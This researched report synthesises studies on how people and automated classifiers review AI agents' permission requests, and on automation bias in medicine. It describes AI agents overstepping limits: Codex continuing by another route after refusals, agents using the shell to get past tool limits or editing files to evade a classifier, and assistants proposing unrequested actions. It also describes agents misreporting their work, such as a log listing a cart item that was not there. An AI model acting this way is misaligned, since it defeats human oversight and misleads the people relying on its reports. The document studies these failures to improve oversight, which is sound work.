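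The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those it should have stopped. It let 36.8% of all the actions skip the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. The classifier checked the other 160 actions, allowing 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

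Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate for its classifier on real traffic. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts these figures, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

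Auto mode's miss rate has ranged from 7% to 81%, depending mainly on which bad actions it faced. The same is probably true of people, so neither the 13.6% catch rate for humans nor the 89% catch rate for auto mode is a general fact. AmPermBench tests only the automated reviewer. People might have an advantage on its ambiguous cases, because the person who gave the instruction knows which servers they meant.

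### A simulated day with an AI assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants with no professional software background each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked for, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven overreached, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

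One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review first | Own standing rules |
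|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting rules |

Standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Every attempt to read private information was an overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

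Yan could not establish why people with rules approved more. Part of the reason may be that people who had chosen "never" for a kind of request no longer saw those requests, which left only the others to answer them. This cannot explain the whole difference, because the group with rules blocked fewer overreaching actions even when automatic blocks are counted as its own. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

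Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should ever do certain things. In the standing-rules group, 56 later requests were for overreaching actions that the participant had said should never happen, and participants approved 24 of them. Forgetting is unlikely to explain these approvals, because the session lasted only about 11 minutes.

The automated-review group tested the previous section's idea that approvers should do better if a filter removes harmless requests. The automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven overreaching ones. This raised the share of overreaching requests from 39% to 70%. Participants also knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of. Filtering saved them time, but they blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the group that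 saw everything. Filtering might still help where overreaching requests are rare, since 39% is already a far higher share than most approvers will see.

Yan assigned most participants to groups at random but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group only. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between setting standing rules and approving each action was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

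### Why one group caught 13.6% and another 59.6%

Detection varied widely with the kind of action, even within Yan's study. Among people who decided on every action, 79% refused to let the assistant announce their travel publicly, about 65% refused to let it read their private messages and only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The same people made these decisions in the same session, from requests written in the same style. The detection rate for the airport call was even lower than for Anthropic's dangerous commands. However, Yan counted an action as overreach if the user had not asked for it, whether or not it did harm, so someone who approved the call may have read the request carefully and decided that it was helpful.

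Wording probably accounts for part of the gap. Yan's participants read sentences such as "Post publicly that you're going traveling" and could open a panel to see the tool's technical name, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on this factor in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one lists them by time and the other links them to the combined consequences of the agent's actions. Comparing those two separates the effect of arranging information better from the effect of giving approvers more of it.

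Bad actions were also much rarer in Anthropic's study than in Yan's. Yan's participants saw 7 among 18 requests, while Anthropic's saw one per session, and some sessions had more than 50 requests. In Wolfe's baggage-screening task, rarity raised misses by 23 percentage points. An effect of that size would explain about half of the 46-point gap here, but nobody has tested this.

Session length explains much less. Yan's participants made 18 decisions, too few to cause much fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

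The two groups also came to the task with different expectations. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and they had no other work. They had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, five of which described it doing something the user had not requested. Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. In the flight-simulator experiments described earlier, people missed failures only when they also had other work, so the fact that Yan's participants had none could make a large difference.

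The measures from the previous section allow a rough comparison of the groups. Yan's participants refused 59.6% of overreaching actions and about 6% of necessary ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. If Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse requests of all kinds, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. On that assumption, the testers were worse than Yan's participants at telling bad actions from good ones and more reluctant to refuse. Better wording or training might help approvers tell the difference, but approvers who expect every request to be fine also need a reason to object.

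### Checking an agent's work with minutes to spare

Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request. Three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent works in a web browser, suggest that more time does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 employees of a large technology company for each study, all of them familiar with agents.

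In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs and could watch it, correct it and check its results. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer.

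Another participant asked the agent for a pizza and some side dishes. The cart held two items, but the agent's log listed three, and the participant believed the log. As with the note on the Northgate invoice, the person was checking the agent's work against the agent's own report.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done, and asked participants whether its final answers were right. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so this ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this mistake by showing that the plan was sensible without making it clear when a step was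 carried out badly.

In the final study, 12 new participants used both the original display and an improved one built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Half of the answers they checked were wrong. With the improved display, overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, and the average time for participants who found an error fell from 271 seconds to 230.

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the original display and the new one. Accuracy rose only because participants wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the new display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was also higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A display can therefore make approvers faster and more confident without making them better at finding errors. In *Looks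 Fine to Me* (2026), programmers supervising an agent were also often highly confident while missing defects that gave no visible warning.

Participants in the final study spent nearly four minutes on each answer, could search the web, and saw wrong answers half the time. Few approvers will work in conditions this good, yet the participants still missed almost half of the errors. But they were judging finished answers to research questions, which can take longer to check than a single action.

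Supervision looks more useful in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. Twenty-two participants each completed eight tasks alone on websites containing one dark pattern, and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip it if they disagreed.

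Across 16 dark patterns, people avoided ten more often when supervising than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. Some of the differences were large:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
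| Relevant information hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary account registration | 40% | 25% |

About 11 people contributed to each percentage, so a single person could move one by roughly nine points.

Much of the participants' success may be due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the sixteen dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five, shown in the table, are also the ones on which supervising participants did worst. Supervisors avoided more than 90% of the patterns that the agent could handle alone, but as few as 25% of those it left to them.

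Participants often avoided harm without recognising it. Some stopped a task because the agent had skipped the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trap further down the page that they had not seen. Supervision also narrowed their attention to whatever the agent was doing. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. One said the agent had clicked on a product and added, "I did not even see other ones." An approver who sees only the supplier an agent chose has the same problem, because the request does not show what the agent passed over.

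### What Claude Code users approve in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The rate alone is not enough to establish this, as the arithmetic in the first section showed. But if 1% of requests were bad and users caught 13.6% of those, as the testers did, only about one refusal in 22 would stop a bad action. The rest would block acceptable actions, so refusing would mostly seem like a waste of time to users.

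The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that the same users do reject some proposals. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rate does not measure how often they detect problems. Plans also arrive less often than single requests and describe the work in ordinary language. Either difference could affect the rejection rate, and Anthropic's figures do not separate the two effects.

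The 97% also covers only the requests that users still receive. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow every command to a programming language such as Python at another 43%. An agent can use Python to delete files or send data, so the second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first. At some point, 62% of users had also switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An organisation that counts only the requests its staff answered could greatly overestimate how much of an agent's work people reviewed.

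Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

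These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags as well as on how much harm occurs. For example, two equally safe modes could each produce 63 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic does not say how many sessions of each kind the system flagged or how many took place.

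Users also chose their own mode, and engineers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Because so many users have broad rules, some of the harm in "manual" sessions may also have come from actions that nobody was asked about. The comparison agrees with the experiment, and the gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. But the experiment is much better evidence because every tester's command also went to auto mode.

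### Practitioners' own accounts

Software practitioners say they review requests more carefully than the experiment suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default.

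These answers may be honest and still consistent with a detection rate of 13.6%, because some careful readers may be in the same position as the accounts clerk in the first section. People who volunteer for a survey about permissions may also care about them more than most people do. Salerno and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can differ from behaviour.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring." Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and deciding not to read anything. A rest rule would not have helped that person, because the problem was the deadline.

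Most people seem to give some requests more attention than others. In all, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to handle a long stream of requests, but it works only if dangerous requests are recognizable at a glance. An approver who skims for the word "delete" will miss a deletion inside a script with a harmless name.

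Refusing a request may not stop an agent from achieving the same result another way. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. An organisation therefore needs to rule out such a workaround before it counts a refusal as a detected bad action.

The same problem appears in public reports of agents misusing files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 such reports between February 2024 and March 2026, including confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. In 77 of them, limits on the agent's built-in tools did not cover the shell, so an agent that could not open a file with one tool could still read it with a shell command.

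Failures of human review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it (a few reports involved both problems). Paying more attention to approval requests would not have prevented actions that the agent took without asking. People post about incidents that they notice and find striking, so these counts cannot show how often either failure happens.

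Training can only partly help people understand uninformative approval requests. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, changed it and then searched it. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and even an expert cannot know what that is without opening the script.

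The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes and lists the files the agent has added, altered, deleted or renamed, so that the user can accept or discard the changes. The user judges what the agent did instead of predicting it from a command. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, agents that could see the effects of their commands noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes.

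This kind of review would have prevented many of the losses in the reports. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent. Review cannot help with actions that have effects outside the computer, such as a payment or an email, or with a password the agent has already read. YoloFS therefore still asks the user before an agent opens a sensitive file, and the request names the file instead of the command.

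## Medical sign-off of machine advice and drafts

In medical sign-off, a clinician takes responsibility for an order, a reading or a message prepared by someone else or by a machine. Hospitals have a clinician check this work before it is used because they cannot take back a dose of a drug or a message that a patient has already acted on. Junior doctors or technologists used to prepare the work, but now software often does. For example, a radiologist signs a report after seeing software's rating of the image, or a family doctor sends a patient a reply that a language model wrote.

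Clinicians are better prepared to review machine advice and drafts than most people who approve agent actions are to do their job. They train for years, can lose their licence and know that a mistake may injure someone. If knowledge and personal responsibility were enough to catch a machine's mistakes, clinicians would catch most of them.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after a breast scan. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

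| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not see that its least experienced radiologists were much easier to mislead than its most experienced ones.

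Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated wrongly without one. A wrong rating may also be off by only one category, so it does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

In an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers' eyes also settled less often and for less time in those cases, so the AI's suggestion seems to have changed how they searched the image as well as what they concluded from it. The words "bank details verified" in a payment request's summary could have the same effect on a finance manager, who may never read the account line.

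Reading speed is harder to interpret. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment spent less time on each mammogram as the experiment went on, regardless of their experience. The researchers did not control the pace, so the result does not show that reading faster caused the errors. The English screening experts described earlier also sped up but found as many cancers as before. A later section covers what an approver's dwell time can show.

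Real screening with AI has gone much better than these experiments might suggest. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without); an increase would have been a sign that readers were missing cancers.

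The results of the trial and the experiments can both be right, because software that is usually correct can improve the average result while making its own mistakes harder for people to catch. A screening programme may accept this trade-off because it aims to increase the total number of cancers found. The trade-off is worse for an approver, whose whole purpose is to catch the agent's mistakes.

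### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

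Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they got only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice right. But the comparison group had correct advice throughout, so some of the gap comes from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice.

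A Spanish simulation comes closer to separating the two. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in some, chosen at random. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not.

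So doctors often made the same mistake as the machine without seeing its suggestion. Seeing the suggestion accounts for at most 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of those 17. The 38.8% is itself a problem for anyone who relies on a person as a second check, because doctors and diagnostic software seem to make mistakes on the same cases. Similarly, Anthropic's testers and its automated reviewer tended to miss the same commands.

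The assistant was still useful overall. It raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. (One of the three researchers works for the company that makes it.)

A 2026 review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below the level people reached without any.

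Doctors don't simply defer, though. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access must have passed over much correct advice. They had no way to tell the model's correct answers from its errors, so telling them to trust it less would have protected them from some errors but made them miss even more correct answers.

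### Whether explanations help

An explanation should supply that, since a doctor who can follow the machine's reasoning can look for the step where it goes wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

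| Form of advice | Accuracy compared with working alone | Cases in which GPT-4's first answer was wrong | Followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | +5.0 points | 5 of 20 | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points | 7 of 20 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 4 of 20 | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Doctors followed wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as without it (last column), which does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

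The gain more likely came from cases where the model was right. GPT-4 was correct slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and doctors may have accepted a correct diagnosis more readily when they could see how it followed from the scan. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, but they point out that this restriction also removed the cases where the advice made the most difference.

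The figure for ranked lists may be as high as 80% because a list of five possibilities looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives, which could discourage doctors from considering any themselves. The list's wrong answers may also have been more believable, since they came from a different set of cases.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check independently. This suggests that approvers need an easy way to check a request against an outside source, such as a link to the signed contract, more than they need a longer explanation of the agent's reasoning.

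Another common proposal is for people to reach their own view before they see the machine's. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, used this order with 28 doctors and five cases of rare blood disease. Each doctor gave a diagnosis alone, another after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT, and a third after reading its reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved significantly. But when ChatGPT's suggestions omitted the correct diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve and sometimes abandoned a better answer for a worse one, even though they had made their own diagnosis first.

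### Drafted replies to patients

The medical task closest to approving an agent's action is checking a message drafted by a model before sending it. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

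Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Their detection rate was between those of Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

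Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An organisation that treats an edit as proof of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful even though they missed the error.

Doctors seem to be much choosier in real clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several systems in live use, where the draft appears below the patient's message and the clinician can start from it or from a blank page. Clinicians used only 12% of drafts in one system and 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% later, and 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

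Much of the difference may be explained by whether clinicians can start from a blank page. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, doctors were asked to review drafts, so each draft became the reply unless they changed it. Clinicians who can start from a blank page use the draft only if they choose to. An agent's approval request resembles the simulation, because the action is ready to run and the approver has no easy way to do the job from scratch. Low use of drafts does not prove that doctors read them carefully, because a busy doctor may ignore them altogether.

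Careful checking also uses up the time that drafts are supposed to save. In one live trial that Hu and colleagues include, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes similar findings from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. A clinic that bought the software to save time will be tempted to check less, but the checking is necessary. In a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, doctors judged that about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

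### Drug alerts and the meaning of an override

When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and displays an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overriding it is much like letting a command run after an automated reviewer has blocked it, as an engineer might.

Doctors override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to a review cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Many overrides are correct because the doctor has information that the software lacks, though people often quote such figures as evidence that doctors ignore warnings. When an alert warns against combining two drugs, for example, the patient may have taken them together for years without trouble, or the doctor may have already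 arranged the blood tests that make the combination safe.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 alerts point to a real danger. A doctor who responds perfectly will override the other 950, a rate of 95%. If the hospital set a target override rate of 80%, the doctor would have to make 150 unnecessary changes to patients' treatment to meet it. Like the approval rate in the first section, the override rate can't be used to distinguish this doctor from one who overrides 95% of alerts without reading them.

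An override rate can also fall without anyone paying more attention to the alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital withdrew irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists may have become more attentive, but the withdrawal alone could explain the drop. If 500 of every 1,000 alerts had been ones that everybody overrode, removing them would turn 930 overrides in 1,000 into 430 in 500, which is also 86%.

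Someone with clinical knowledge has to examine a sample of overrides to find out whether they are sound. One such review looked at alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts with many other drugs. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that had arrived at the same time.

Timing also affects how often prescribers override alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched staff on three heart wards in a London hospital respond to 119 alerts. Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times. The gap was widest for a reminder to assess the patient's risk of blood clots, which they overrode 14 of 15 times on rounds and 6 of 19 times otherwise. Doctors said they normally did these assessments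 in the afternoon and had no time for them before the round moved to the next bed.

On those rounds the senior doctor usually decided what to prescribe and a junior typed it in. The alert therefore appeared to the junior, who had the least authority to change the decision, and the senior doctor often never knew about it. Companies can easily recreate this arrangement by having an assistant click through approval requests on a director's behalf.

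The hospital also required a reason for overriding the clot reminder, which reappeared for every drug. One doctor admitted reaching the point "where you are clicking without sometimes looking". The same doctor had sometimes forgotten to select the override, and as a result a patient's potassium was never prescribed. IMDA's suggestion that approvers justify their decisions in writing could cause similar problems if it applied to dozens of requests a day.

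### Overload or desensitisation

Approval fatigue could arise in two ways, which Ancker and colleagues tried to separate for alerts. In what they call cognitive overload, people receive too much information, much of it useless, and cannot pick out what matters. In desensitisation, people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital should remove useless alerts if overload is the cause, but could keep the same number and change how they look if the cause is desensitisation.

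The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. These contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats of ones the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

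The results for reminders mostly fit overload:

- For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder.
- For each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, they were 10% less likely to accept one.
- The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

The first figure implies that if a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a similar clinician who gets five would accept about 10% (20% × 0.7 × 0.7). The second clinician would act on about 0.5 reminders per visit, compared with 0.6 for the first. Adding reminders would therefore reduce the total number clinicians act on, much as extra requests wear out the reviewer in Turan's model.

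Desensitisation should have made acceptance peak early and then decline. Only one of six newly introduced reminders followed that pattern, the one for flu vaccination in older patients. Its acceptance probably fell because more of these patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

Drug alerts provided less evidence about either explanation, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they had a 99.9% chance of overriding it again for the same patient. This may be reasonable, since a drug combination that was acceptable for a patient is usually still acceptable a few months later. But if the first override was a mistake, clinicians will probably repeat it each time the alert appears.

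The study compared clinicians with one another, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients and less time for preventive care. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses patients had but had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), a larger study from a hospital in Seoul, seems at first to contradict them. It followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million alerts for 18 months after the hospital introduced a new system. The alerts appeared as a line under the prescription and required no response. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, towards the low end of the usual range. But the rate began to climb after about a year, and it averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

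Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use may have made doctors familiar with the system and tired of it. But the number of alerts also rose at about the same time, and overrides increased most among doctors who received the most alerts, a pattern that overload would also produce. For approvers, the evidence therefore supports cutting useless and repeated requests more strongly than redesigning the screen every few months. In the New York figures, clinicians with more patients responded no worse than those with fewer, so a limit on total working hours probably would not have helped much.

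### A daily limit on slides

One medical job has a legal limit on how many decisions a worker can make. Cytotechnologists examine cervical smears under a microscope for abnormal cells, and most slides are normal. In the late 1980s, American newspapers reported that overworked technologists at high-volume laboratories were missing cancers, and Congress tightened the law with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

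Under the federal regulations that followed, a technologist may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work for all employers, and must spread that number over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes a slide. A technologist on a four-hour shift may examine only 50. The regulations describe 100 as an absolute maximum, not a target. A supervisor must set each technologist's limit based on their measured performance and reassess it at least every six months.

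The individual limit is more useful for approvers than the number 100, which applies to one kind of slide and one kind of search. The English breast-screening experts showed no decline in detection by their 200th case, and a payments office would have no reason to expect its own limit to be 100 or 200.

The regulations also require a pathologist to confirm any slide that a technologist considers abnormal, so false alarms get a second look. Slides that the technologist calls normal ordinarily wouldn't, so laboratories must have a qualified person rescreen at least 10% of negative cases before reporting those results. These include randomly selected cases and cases from patients with a higher risk of cervical cancer. Mistaken approvals of AI agent actions are likewise less likely to get a second look than mistaken refusals.

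Rescreening a random sample of negative slides does more to measure mistakes than to correct them. If a technologist examines 10,000 slides, of which 200 are abnormal, and misses 40 of the abnormal ones, the technologist will call 9,840 slides negative. A random 10% of these will contain about four of the missed cases. The laboratory can correct those four and estimate that about 40 were missed in total, although by chance the sample could easily contain as few as one or as many as eight.

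Rechecking a sample of approvals works only with large numbers. If a finance manager handles 1,000 requests and approves five of the ten bad ones, a second look at 10% of the approvals has a 59% chance of finding none of the five. An office of that size would learn more from seeded tests, or from rechecking every payment of the riskiest kind. The smear regulations also include an annual examination in which technologists read slides with known diagnoses, though technologists who know they are being examined may take more care than usual.

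### How far expertise protects

Experts agree with wrong advice less often than beginners do. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, when the supposed AI rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often.

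The protection from experience is far from complete. The very experienced radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average, yet they still gave the wrong rating in over half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. There were only five of them, so the exact figure is uncertain, but experience would look insufficient as a safeguard even if the true error rate were much lower.

Some of the protection may come from experts paying less attention to machines in general. In Yu and colleagues' study, correct suggestions helped junior doctors but did not significantly help specialists. In Ancker and colleagues' records, physicians were about a quarter as likely as nurse practitioners to accept a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely on alerts more because they have less training in pharmacology. Nobody checked which group was right more often,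 so the physicians may have been using their knowledge or merely disregarding the software.

Expertise may also fade in people who work with a machine every day. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies they did without the AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time before its use became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study made a single comparison of two periods, and something else may have changed between them. If the AI caused the drop, even an organisation's most experienced engineers could become less able to catch an agent's mistakes as approvers after a few years of letting the agent do the engineering.

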